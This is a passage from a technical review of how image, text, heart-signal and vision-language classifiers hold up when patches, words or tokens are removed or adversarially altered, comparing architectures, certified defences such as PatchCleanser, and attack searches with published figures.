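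Studies that hold the architecture fixed give better evidence about training. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) trained ConvNeXt on images that contained patches from other images, and reports that this improved ConvNeXt under random PatchDrop in every case tested. On a coarser 7 by 7 grid, the Tiny and Small versions of ConvNeXt overtook the original Swin models. The same training changed Swin very little, perhaps because Swin already ignored out-of-place patches. *MixPro* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of mixing training images for DeiT-S. Its own method gave the highest accuracy at every level of removal, although accuracy on intact images rose only from 79.8% to 81.3%. *DropKey* (2022) found that transformers handled random removal better if training had randomly blocked some of their attention.

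Architecture still seems to matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested networks that had all been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. BiT, a convolutional network with ordinary small filters, lost most of its accuracy by 50% removal despite this pretraining. RepLKNet, whose filters measure up to 31 by 31, was about as accurate as ViT, and more accurate at extreme levels of removal. It also did much better than ViT when the salient patches were removed. One plausible reason RepLKNet did better than BiT is that a wide filter can use visible content on the far side of a gap, but the two networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filter size.

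These results support a narrower claim than the one from 2021. Convolutional networks with small filters and older training recipes fail when black squares cover much of an image, but convolution itself does not cause the failure. The best remaining evidence that attention helps is Swin's lead over ConvNeXt when much of the image is removed, since those networks were so closely matched.

### Encoders from 2026

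Many current image encoders learn from unlabelled images before being trained to classify. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden patches from the visible ones, so it might be expected to tolerate removal well. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) tested an MAE that had also been trained on labelled images. Its accuracy stayed high with the most-attended 50% of patches removed, dropped sharply beyond 60% removal, and was still 60.8% with 90% removed. The paper calls this masking adversarial, but it selects patches by attention, which makes it saliency-guided removal. The test also covered only selected ImageNet classes, with 50 images each, so the 60.8% isn't comparable with DeiT-B's 37%.

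The paper concludes that the MAE can form a meaningful representation from whichever patches remain. Alternatively, attention may be a poor guide to which patches the model relies on, in which case removing the most-attended ones would do limited damage. Comparing the results with those from removing the same number of patches at random would help distinguish these explanations.

Pretraining by masking doesn't on its own guarantee tolerance of missing patches. *Growing to See* (2026) compared two MAE encoders with the same final architecture, ViT-L. One was pretrained at full size throughout, and the other by Stacking, which adds layers as training proceeds. Their accuracies on intact images differed by only 0.84 percentage points, but with half the patches removed at random, the Stacking model kept about 75% of its intact accuracy and the other about 52%. Both had only 50,000 steps of pretraining,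 and longer training might change the gap.

*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three encoders that learn from images and captions: CLIP, which learns to match images with texts; a version of CLIP whose training included masked images; and DREAM, which also trains on masked images and learns to reconstruct images. None was trained on the labels of the test classes. When more than 20% of the image was missing, both encoders trained on masked images beat CLIP, but only by about 0.7%. When more than 80% was missing, DREAM's accuracy was more than 6.2 times CLIP's. CLIP's accuracy may have been close to zero at that point, so DREAM's could still be too low to be useful.

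*CODI* (2026) tested a new training method for self-supervised transformers under random and attention-guided removal. The method beat its comparison models in both tests, and its lead under random removal grew as more of the image was removed. The broad 2021 finding that vision transformers can classify many images from a fraction of their patches thus still holds. The fraction they need depends on pretraining as well as architecture.

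### Comparison with people

When Kassaw and colleagues compared models with people, the condition most like random PatchDrop was diffuse occlusion, in which the object is visible through the holes in something like a fence or foliage. It reduced the models' accuracy much more than people's, especially for models built on convolutional networks. The occlusion was natural or realistic, so black squares can't be the whole reason that convolutional networks struggle with scattered removal.

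Ruiz and colleagues tested only models, using simulated kitchen scenes in which one of three objects moved in front of the object to be recognized. They counted how many of a network's originally correct answers stayed correct, which accounts for differences in how well each network handles simulated images. ConvNeXt and Swin behaved similarly for most positions, and both lost many correct answers as the covering object approached the centre. Swin was modestly more robust when the overlap was greatest, which agrees with the PatchDrop results for the same networks.

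*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) covered parts of images with colours taken from the object or from its surroundings, and used black as a control. The matching colours made recognition harder for people, and colours from the scene did more harm than colours from the object. Most of the transformers tested showed a similar trend. Black makes it obvious which part of the image is missing, so a transformer's accuracy with black patches may overstate its accuracy when the covering object blends into the scene.

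## Searching for the image patches whose removal does most harm

PatchDrop's random and DINO-guided masks do not depend on how the tested classifier responds. Finding the patches whose removal does most harm to a particular classifier requires running that classifier, and the number of runs limits how many masks the search can cover. Search methods use anywhere from a single run with gradients to about 10,000 runs per image.

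### Sliding one mask over the image

The simplest search moves one square mask across the image and classifies the image at every position. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) did this with handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The grey mask measured 7 by 7 pixels and moved one pixel at a time, so it had 22 positions in each direction and the search ran the classifier 22 × 22 = 484 times. Because this covers every position, if all 484 answers are right, no single mask of that size and colour can cause an error on that image.

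McCoyd and colleagues arranged the classifier's answers in a grid, with one cell for each mask position. For most unaltered digits, the classifier gave the same answer at every position or made errors at only a few scattered ones. A few digits had large clusters of errors. A single error means that the classifier fails on that digit under adversarial removal. The classifier had trained on digits with a randomly placed square missing, and an extra input marked the missing pixels, so unfamiliarity with grey squares probably did not cause these errors.

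The same search takes much more computation on photographs. A 64 by 64 mask has 161 × 161 = 25,921 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Moving the mask 33 pixels at a time reduces this to 36, but the search may then skip the worst position.

### Ranking patches by gradient

Gradients give a rough estimate for every patch at once. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss at pixel i, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. If x_i is the pixel's original value and f_i the fill value, replacing a patch P with the fill changes the loss by approximately

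Σ g_i (f_i − x_i), summed over the pixels i in P.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give every g_i, so ranking all 196 patches takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and turning a patch black is a large one. It also treats each patch separately, so it can miss two patches that matter only when both are removed.

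In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ranked patches by a simpler score, the average size of the gradient over a patch's pixels, which ignores the fill. They then replaced the highest-scoring patch with pixels optimized to mislead the classifier. This reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 24.00%, compared with 31.57% for a randomly chosen patch. For DeiT-S, the ranking did worse than random choice, reducing accuracy to 11.70% rather than 7.41%. Choosing the patch that received the most attention did slightly better than random choice, at 6.25%. These rankings might perform differently if the patch were simply blanked.

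### Trying every pair of masks

*PatchCleanser* makes exhaustive search practical by using a small, fixed set of masks. It defends a classifier against an attacker who can fill one square anywhere in the image with any pixels. The defender knows roughly how large the square is but not where it is, so the masks must form a covering set, meaning that at least one mask hides the whole square wherever it is.

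For an image n pixels wide, an attacked square p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

This width leaves no gaps, because a square that starts too far to the right to fit under one mask starts at or beyond the left edge of the next. A square covering 3% of a 224 by 224 image is 39 pixels wide. With k = 6, the 36 masks are each 69 pixels wide and spaced 31 pixels apart. With k = 3, nine masks are enough, but each has to be 100 pixels wide.

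In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image under each mask alone. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it runs a second round for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, keeping that mask in place and classifying the image with each mask from the set added in turn. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns that answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer. With 36 masks, an unaltered image usually needs 36 classifier runs or a small multiple of that, while the worst case needs about 36 × 36 = 1,296.

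Suppose the undefended classifier correctly labels the clean (unattacked) image under every pair of masks from the set, including pairs that use the same mask twice. PatchCleanser is then guaranteed to return the right answer whatever the attacker puts in the square.

- At least one mask hides the attacker's square completely. The image under that mask is the same as the clean image under that mask, so the answer is right. If the answers in the first round all agree, they must therefore agree on the correct class.
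- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round. One of the second masks hides the attacker's square and produces the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that hides the square gives a minority answer, and that answer is right. Adding any second mask produces a clean image with two masks on it, so all the second-round answers are right too. PatchCleanser therefore returns the correct class before it falls back on the majority.

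A test image passes certification if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks and each pair of them. This takes 36 runs with single masks and 630 with pairs, or 666 in total. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

This is the definition of accuracy under adversarial removal from the start of the report, with the choice limited to 666 masks. Certified accuracy therefore has two meanings. For the defended classifier, it is a lower bound on accuracy against any attack on a single square of the assumed size, including blanking the square. For the undefended classifier, it is the exact accuracy under the worst pair of masks in the set. It doesn't cover masks at positions between those in the set, other fills, or smaller masks. A smaller mask might hide a dog's head but leave a misleading background that the larger mask would have hidden.

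PatchCleanser's ImageNet results cover three architectures. One of them, ResMLP, divides the image into patches as a ViT does, but combines information across them without attention. The figures are percentages, and the defended accuracy on intact images is for the 2% setting.

| Network | Intact, undefended | Intact, defended | Worst pair, masks for a 1% square | Worst pair, 2% square | Worst pair, 3% square |
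|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| ViT | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

The masks for a 2% square are 64 pixels wide, so a pair hides at most 16% of the image. The worst pair lowered ViT's accuracy by about 23 percentage points, while removing half the patches at random lowered the accuracy of DeiT-B, a similar transformer, by about six. This comparison is loose because the two networks were trained differently and two large squares are more compact than 98 scattered patches. Averaging over the same 666 masks, instead of taking the worst, would give a much better estimate of the gap between worst-case and random removal without extra runs.

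The gap between architectures is also much smaller here than under random removal. ResNet is nine points behind ViT, whereas with half the patches blacked out at random, Naseer and colleagues' ResNet50 was almost 70 points behind DeiT-S. The gap may be smaller partly because two large squares create far fewer edges than dozens of small ones, and partly because PatchCleanser fine-tunes its classifiers on images with two randomly placed squares missing.

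The result depends on both the mask set and the classifier. With fewer masks, each has to be wider, so the worst pair hides more of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT's certified accuracy against a square covering 2% of the image was 62.2% with 36 masks, which took 672 milliseconds per image, and 44.3% in a faster setting that took 79 milliseconds. For a square 112 pixels wide, the masks are 130 pixels wide and a pair can hide 65% of the image, but ViT still classified 20.5% of images correctly under every pair.

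Giving the attacker more freedom also lowers certified accuracy. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against one square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of up to that area. Covering all the rectangles took masks of six shapes, from long horizontal strips to long vertical ones. Accuracy was 63.2% against a single 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. Certifying against two squares requires checking every combination of four masks, which usually hide more of the image than two masks do, so the freedom to choose two places doesn't explain the whole drop.

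### Greedy search and training on the worst masks

Learning to give the right answer under its worst masks would raise a classifier's certified accuracy. Saha and colleagues tried this with Greedy Cutout, which trains the classifier on pairs of masks found by greedy search. With 36 masks, the search runs the classifier an extra 71 times for each training image.

They reduced this to 26 by combining the two mask sizes. The search first tries the nine large masks and picks the one with the highest loss. Four of the 36 smaller masks together cover that large mask, so the search then tries those four and again keeps the one with the highest loss. With this small mask in place, another 9 + 4 runs find a second large mask and a second small one. The search yields two versions of each training image, one with the pair of large masks and one with the pair of small masks.

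The following table gives ResNet's certified accuracy, in per cent, after training with masks chosen in different ways. Certification used 36 masks throughout. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Masks used in training | Extra runs per image | ImageNet, 3% square | CIFAR-10, 2.4% square | SVHN, 2.4% square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, both sizes | 0 | 50.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
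| Guided by Grad-CAM, both sizes | 4 | 51.1 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Greedy, both sizes | 26 | 56.6 | 84.3 | 67.5 |
| Greedy, small masks only | 71 | 57.6 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Exhaustive, small masks only | 666 | not reported | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Masks guided by Grad-CAM were hardly better than random ones on ImageNet and slightly worse on SVHN. Saha and colleagues suspect that the long edges of a mask interact with the image content around them, so hiding the most salient region doesn't always do the most harm. Greedy search brought much larger gains, and exhaustive search did almost no better than greedy search.

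Each row describes a differently trained network, so the table doesn't measure how many errors each search would find in the same network. Greedy search might often miss the worst pair and still find one harmful enough to be nearly as useful in training. One could check this by running greedy and exhaustive search on one fixed classifier and counting the images for which only exhaustive search finds an error.

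The gains were similar across architectures. On ImageNet, with a 3% square patch and 36 masks, training on the greedy masks instead of PatchCleanser's random squares raised certified accuracy from 50.9% to 56.6% for ResNet, from 58.1% to 62.3% for ViT and from 55.0% to 59.4% for ConvNeXt. Accuracy on intact images fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Training on random masks from the certification set gave certified accuracies of 50.3%, 58.3% and 54.5%, about the same as PatchCleanser's squares, so the gain came from choosing harmful masks, not from training on the masks later used for certification.

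Even after this training, ViT's certified accuracy remained about 20 points below its accuracy on intact images, partly because some pairs of masks hide the whole object.

### Attacks with plain rectangles

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) searches for the size and position of its patches, whereas PatchCleanser's masks have a fixed size and position. The attack places three single-colour rectangles on the image, each defined by two opposite corners, so it searches over 12 coordinates. It needs only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients.

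A small recurrent network proposes the coordinates one after another, and the classifier then scores the covered image. The proposing network learns from a reward of

ln(1 − y) − A/σ²,

where y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, A is the area covered and σ controls the penalty on area. The reward is highest when the classifier is confident that the correct class is wrong and the rectangles are small. Over thousands of attempts, the network learns to propose more harmful rectangles for the image.

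Yang and colleagues compared this with Fawzi and Frossard's 2016 random search, which tries 10,000 sets of rectangles and keeps the best. They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the average percentage of the image covered.

| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Random search, grey | Learned search, grey | Learned search, any colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.8 | 18.05 | 6.57 | 5.41 |
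| DenseNet121 | 74.1 | 19.82 | 6.87 | 5.73 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.2 | 19.22 | 7.88 | 6.23 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8 | 16.61 | 5.35 | 4.11 |

The learned search reduced the accuracy of all four networks to zero, while the random search left it between 0.1% and 0.8%. The learned search used about 9,700 runs per image, almost as many as the random search, but covered roughly a third as much area. An experimenter with only the random search would have greatly overestimated how much of an image must be hidden to defeat these networks.

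For ResNet50, 6.57% of the image is about 13 of the 196 patches. Ruiz and colleagues found that older convolutional networks lost half their accuracy when about 10% of the patches were removed at random, so choosing the location removes all of the accuracy while hiding less of the image. But 6.57% is an average, and the area had no upper limit, so some images may have needed much larger rectangles. The results also don't give the accuracy when the hidden area is capped at a fixed size.

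The fill itself may also cause some of the harm. Flat grey squares distort ResNet-50's predictions even when they hide little of importance, and letting the search choose the colour reduced the covered area by about another fifth. Repeating the attack with blur in the same rectangles would show how much of the harm comes from the missing content.

The most extreme result came from a network trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel. Despite this training, coloured rectangles covering 0.48% of the image on average, slightly less than a single 16 by 16 patch, reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to zero.

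All these networks are convolutional and date from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newer encoders described in the previous section, some of which learned by reconstructing hidden patches.

### Hiding a patch and overwriting it

Plain rectangles are much less effective when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Yang and colleagues assigned each image a target class and allowed up to 50,000 runs. Coloured rectangles covering 18.45% of the image on average made ResNet50 give the target answer for 25.9% of images, compared with 99.7% for small squares of texture covering 9.97%. The search took these textures from a collection that imitates the surfaces typical of each class, such as a leopard's coat.

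Yang and colleagues explain that plain rectangles can remove information but can't add any. The rectangles still succeed on a quarter of the images, partly because hiding the main object can leave in view a second object that belongs to the target class, and partly because the choice of colour does add a little information.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared randomly damaged patches with patches optimized to cause errors in the same networks. They trained ResNet50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, so that training couldn't explain differences between the two. For random damage, they picked patches at random and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. For the adversarial test, they replaced a patch's pixels with noise, then adjusted the noise over 10,000 gradient steps to lower the probability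 of the correct class. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Patches changed, out of 196 | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, random corruption | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 96, random corruption | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| 160, random corruption | 43.4 | 22.1 |
| 1, optimized content | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 2, optimized content | 59.3 | 95.4 |
| 4, optimized content | 87.2 | 100 |

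DeiT-small tolerated random corruption better than ResNet50 at every level. But optimized content in a single patch, half a per cent of the image, changed twice as many of DeiT-small's answers as of ResNet50's. Corrupted patches still show some of their original content, so the upper rows understate the effect of removal. Even so, the two networks rank in the same order as in PatchDrop.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. When a transformer updates the token of patch i, it gives patch j the weight

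α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik),

where Z_ij measures how well the content of patch j matches what patch i is looking for. The weights add up to one. A patch of meaningless noise tends to get a low weight, and the transformer largely ignores it. An attacker who controls the pixels can instead raise Z_ij until the patch takes weight away from the rest of the image. Someone who can only blank the patch has no such control.

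Several of their tests support this explanation. The largest gradient in the image fell inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small but only 0.17% of the time for ResNet50. MLP-Mixer, which divides the image into patches but has no attention, was about as robust as ResNet, and so was Swin, in which each patch attends only to its neighbourhood. Dividing every Z_ij by a number slightly above one, which evens out the weights, made DeiT more robust with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But 8.3% is still small, and most of DeiT's attention usually stayed on the object, so the patch can change the answer without capturing all the attention.

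Location matters less for these transformers than for convolutional networks. A single optimized patch changed between 17% and 60% of ResNet18's answers depending on its position, with the highest rates near the centre. The centre remained the most vulnerable position even when the photographed object was in a corner, perhaps because central pixels influence more of the network. The rates for DeiT-tiny varied less, from about 45% to 75%. This difference fits the Patch-Fool results, in which choosing the patch by gradient helped against ResNet-50 but not DeiT-S. An optimized patch also changed fewer of DeiT-small's answers when it no longer lined up with one of the model's own patches, 47.9% instead of 61.5%.

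Fu and colleagues looked for the point where the ranking of the two architectures reverses. They let the attacker change 0.5% of the pixels, about 250, and varied how many patches those pixels could lie in.

| Where the attacker may change 0.5% of the pixels | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 4 patches | 3.61 | 6.93 |
| 16 patches | 1.44 | 1.24 |
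| All 196 patches | 3.57 | 0.16 |

DeiT-S is less robust than ResNet-50 when the changes are concentrated, but more robust when they are spread out. The ranking also reverses as the changes get stronger. When each pixel in one patch could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, DeiT-S scored 66.83% and ResNet-50 scored 51.16%. With changes of up to 128 levels, DeiT-S scored 14.50% and ResNet-50 scored 24.64%. Fu and colleagues used the official versions of both networks, which were trained differently, but Gu and colleagues found the same weakness with matched training.

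A vision transformer's tolerance of missing or damaged patches therefore doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker who controls what they contain. Other architectures may do better. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested CompNets, convolutional networks designed to recognize partly hidden objects. At each position in the image, a CompNet compares how well the local features fit a model of the object and a general model of things that aren't the object. It ignores positions where the general model fits better.

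Cosgrove and colleagues attacked CompNets and VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, with patches covering up to 10% of each photograph. They searched for both the location and the content of the patches. The table gives the percentage of initially correctly classified photographs that were misclassified after each attack.

| Network | Accuracy on intact images | One textured patch | Four textured patches, same total area | One patch optimized pixel by pixel |
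|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompNet | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
| VGG16 trained on patch attacks | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |

The CompNet did much better than VGG16 even though it had never trained on attacked images. Its method of ignoring hidden regions evidently also works against many patches designed to mislead. Four patches did more harm than a single patch of the same total area, especially to the VGG16 trained on patch attacks.

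The CompNet's advantage came with lower accuracy on German traffic signs, many of which differ only in a digit. It classified 61.7% of intact signs correctly, compared with 95.2% for VGG16. Extra training on small details raised its accuracy to 75.9%, but also raised the success rate of the single textured patch from 23.7% to 40.6%. These attacks used only the networks' outputs, and an attacker with access to a CompNet's gradients might find more harmful patches.

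## Removing words and tokens from the input of language models

Removing a single word such as "not" can change the correct label of a text, whereas removing one patch from a photograph of a dog does not turn it into a photograph of a cat. Neighbouring words are also less redundant than neighbouring patches, so it is seldom possible to tell from the surrounding words that a "not" is missing. Many classified texts are also short. One word of an eight-word question is 12.5% of the input, the same share as about 24 patches of an image divided into 196.

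Deletion also often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Accuracy can therefore fall because evidence is missing, the meaning has changed or the grammar is broken, and a good test has to separate these causes. The effect also depends on whether whole words or tokens are deleted. A tokenizer may split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and deleting only "un" reverses the word's meaning.

### Leave-one-out scores and greedy deletion

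The simplest way to measure a word's importance is to run the classifier with and without it. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class y for the text x, and let x₋ᵢ be the text without its i-th word. The leave-one-out score of that word is

s_i = p(y | x) − p(y | x₋ᵢ).

A word with a high score supports the prediction, and a word with a negative score counts against it. Scoring every word of an n-word text takes n runs plus the run on the full text.

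Greedy deletion by this score is essentially the SEDC search described earlier, with the remaining words scored again after each deletion. A faster version scores the words once and deletes them from highest score to lowest. Deleting ten words from a 500-word review takes 500 scoring runs this way, compared with 500 + 499 + … + 491 = 4,955 for the full greedy search. Input reduction instead deletes the lowest-scoring words first, to test whether the model gives the same answer after the evidence for it is removed.

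In an invented example, a classifier scores the review "This film is never dull and often funny". The score starts at 0.5 and rises by 2 if the text contains "funny". If the text contains "dull", the score rises by 1 when "never" is also present and falls by 1.5 otherwise. The probability of "favourable" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.97 for the full review. Greedy deletion removes "never" first and "funny" second.

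| Word deleted | Round 1: probability after deletion | Round 1: leave-one-out score | Round 2: probability after deletion | Round 2: leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.73 | 0.24 | already deleted | – |
| funny | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| dull | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.19 |
| any other word | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Deleting two particular words changes the answer. Greedy search finds them in 15 runs, while trying every pair takes 28. Random deletion is much less likely to change the answer. Accuracy is 100% when one word is removed at random, 96.4% for two words (27 of the 28 possible pairs leave the answer favourable) and 91.1% for three (51 of the 56 triples).

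The score of "dull" changes sign between the rounds because the word is part of the praise only while "never" is present. This can cause the version of the search that uses less computation to delete the wrong words. If it were allowed to delete three words without a check after each deletion, it would delete "never", "funny" and "dull", and the classifier would again label the remaining text, "This film is and often", as favourable, with a probability of 0.62.

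The two greedy deletions leave "This film is dull and often", which is no longer favourable, as in the earlier review example. A deletion test therefore needs someone to check what the shortened text means.

### Random deletion with the meaning checked

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, added a check for whether deleting a word changed a text's correct label. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on five tasks, then altered only the test texts. One alteration deleted a randomly chosen word. Three annotators read the altered texts, corrected any labels that the deletion had changed and discarded texts that no longer made sense. This took about a minute per text, so they limited the test to 200 texts per task. Correcting the labels amounts to using the error-region definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend.

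Another alteration repeated a random word, as in "What is another name name for vitamin B1?" Repetition breaks the grammar but removes nothing, so it is a rough control for deletion. The table below shows RoBERTa's results. Each task has its own measure, and the best possible score is 100.

| Task | Unaltered texts | One word deleted | One word repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 93.1 | 76.2 | 88.7 |
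| Judging film reviews | 94.0 | 74.5 | 90.1 |
| Labelling names in news stories | 93.3 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 83.9 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| Choosing the sentence that answers a question | 94.9 | 79.9 | 89.3 |

For film reviews, deletion lowered the score by 19.5 points and repetition by 3.9, so broken grammar probably explains only a small part of the loss from deletion. In the tasks on names and sentence similarity, repetition lowered the score almost as much as deletion, so the disturbance itself may be the main cause there. The other three models showed much the same pattern. In one example, RoBERTa chose the right answer to a question about the national anthem song of Switzerland. With "anthem" deleted, it chose a sentence about how often people sing the song at patriotic events.

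These losses are large for the removal of a single random word, especially as the annotators had removed the texts that no longer made sense. The scores for deletion cover 200 selected texts per task, while the scores for unaltered texts and for texts with a repeated word cover the whole test set. Some of the loss may come from this difference, since the selected texts may have been harder or easier than average. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss on film reviews, because the margin of error for 200 texts at 75% accuracy is about six points either way.

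Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to judge altered texts. Participants found that, of the texts changed by deletion, synonym replacement, added or removed negation, or changed word order, 39% still made sense and fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. Of the texts with milder alterations, including repetition and misspelling, 94% kept their meaning. An automatic deletion test that keeps every text and its original label could therefore count many answers as errors on texts that no longer have a right answer.

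Further alterations added less harm than the first. RoBERTa's score on film reviews fell by 11.5 points with one alteration per text and by 14.8 with up to four, averaged over all seven kinds of word-level alteration.

### Learning which words to delete

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, trained one network to choose deletions that would harm another network's performance. The target was a small convolutional network that classified reviews as positive or negative using a fixed vector for each word, so the results do not carry over directly to language models.

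Samadi and Sullivan first made 100 copies of each of 990 film reviews and deleted ten random words from each copy. The deletions fooled the classifier in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. The deleted words included at least one noun in 81.7% of these successes and at least one verb in 77.5%, which Samadi and Sullivan took as a sign that the classifier was especially vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs. Those percentages are weak evidence, because ten random words usually include a noun anyway. If a fifth of the words in a review are nouns, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Judging whether losing nouns matters would require knowing how often the failed attempts also deleted one.

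For the main experiment, they randomly deleted nouns, verbs and adjectives and put a placeholder in each gap. They recorded which deletions fooled the classifier, and trained the second network to predict from the original and shortened reviews whether a deletion would succeed. They then took 100 new reviews, generated 100 random deletions for each, ranked the results by predicted success and tried the top 100 on the classifier. The search resembles worst-of-k, except that predictions replace most runs of the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

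| Share of words deleted | IMDB film reviews | Amazon product reviews | Yelp business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| 1% | 54 | 85 | 81 |
| 5% | 73 | 70 | 55 |
| 10% | 62 | 58 | 18 |
| 15% | 61 | 43 | 15 |

On Yelp, deleting 10% of the input reduced accuracy from 92% to 18%. In one film review, deleting a single adjective changed the classifier's answer. Oddly, on IMDB, deleting 1% reduced accuracy more than deleting 15%. This may be because the ranking puts all 10,000 shortened reviews in one list. The top 100 may then be mostly versions of a few reviews that are easily misclassified after deletions, and these may be different reviews at each deletion rate. For the same reason, the accuracy figures may overstate the effect of deletion on a typical review.

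Samadi and Sullivan did not test random deletion at the same four levels, so the table can't show how much of the harm comes from the choice of words. The 13% from the random test is only a rough guide, because ten words make up a different share of each review. To separate the two effects, they would also need to measure accuracy after randomly deleting the same number of nouns, verbs and adjectives from the same reviews.

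### Heart-signal tokens

In *NESA*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) made such a matched comparison with tokens from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained their model on about 800,000 recordings paired with clinical reports. One network turns a recording into tokens and another combines them into a single vector, which the model compares with the vector for a written description of each diagnosis.

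They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a recording with a given condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. They deleted equal shares of tokens from NESA and from MELP, an earlier model, either at random or in order of how much each token contributed to the match between recording and text. The table gives the drop in AUROC in percentage points, averaged over six sets of diagnoses. With all tokens present, MELP scored about 79.0% and NESA 86.7%.

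| Tokens deleted | MELP, random | MELP, highest-ranked | NESA, random | NESA, highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.64 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 1.86 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 4.43 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 7.78 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |

When 1% of the tokens were removed from MELP's input, choosing them by saliency instead of at random made little difference, but at 20% it made the drop in performance almost eight times as large. The gap was widest for a set of five broad diagnostic classes, where removing the highest-ranked 20% lowered performance by 12.44 points and removing a random 20% lowered it by 0.48. At 1%, random removal did more harm than saliency-guided removal in two of the six sets, so the ranking missed some of the most harmful choices. A direct search for those choices might do even more harm.

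Random deletion caused only small losses partly because Liu and colleagues removed tokens after the first network, whose attention layers had already added information from other parts of the recording to each token. Removing the same stretch of the raw signal would probably do more harm.

MELP depends on a few tokens much more than NESA does. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 37.6% of the total importance in MELP and 6.6% in NESA. An even spread would give 5%. NESA's training encourages an even spread by removing the 5% of tokens that contribute most to the match, in each of three rounds, and requiring the remaining tokens to support the same diagnosis. But a version trained without these removals still had only 10.6% of its importance in the top 5%, so much of the difference from MELP must have another cause.

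NESA also removes its dominant tokens in three rounds during each diagnosis and combines the results. Deleting those tokens beforehand therefore does part of what the model would have done anyway, which may help explain why the losses are so close to zero. The ranking is also less informative for NESA, because the top 20% of tokens differs little from a random 20% when all tokens have nearly the same importance. Trying the deletions directly, as greedy search does, would be a harder test.

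### Image tokens in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes them along with the question. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a system in which a phone or similar device encodes the image and sends the tokens to a language model elsewhere. An attacker on the connection can alter some of the tokens but cannot change their number or size.

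One of their attacks sets randomly chosen tokens to zero. They tried it on six models from two families. The table gives accuracy in per cent on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and MMBench, which contains more general questions.

| Model | OCRBench, intact | 10% zeroed | 50% zeroed | MMBench, intact | 10% zeroed | 50% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.90 | 73.50 | 45.90 | 76.54 | 74.14 | 61.14 |
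| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.70 | 75.00 | 4.60 | 79.87 | 24.69 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.00 | 82.90 | 65.30 | 88.39 | 88.31 | 81.81 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.30 | 79.70 | 65.20 | 81.03 | 80.03 | 76.00 |
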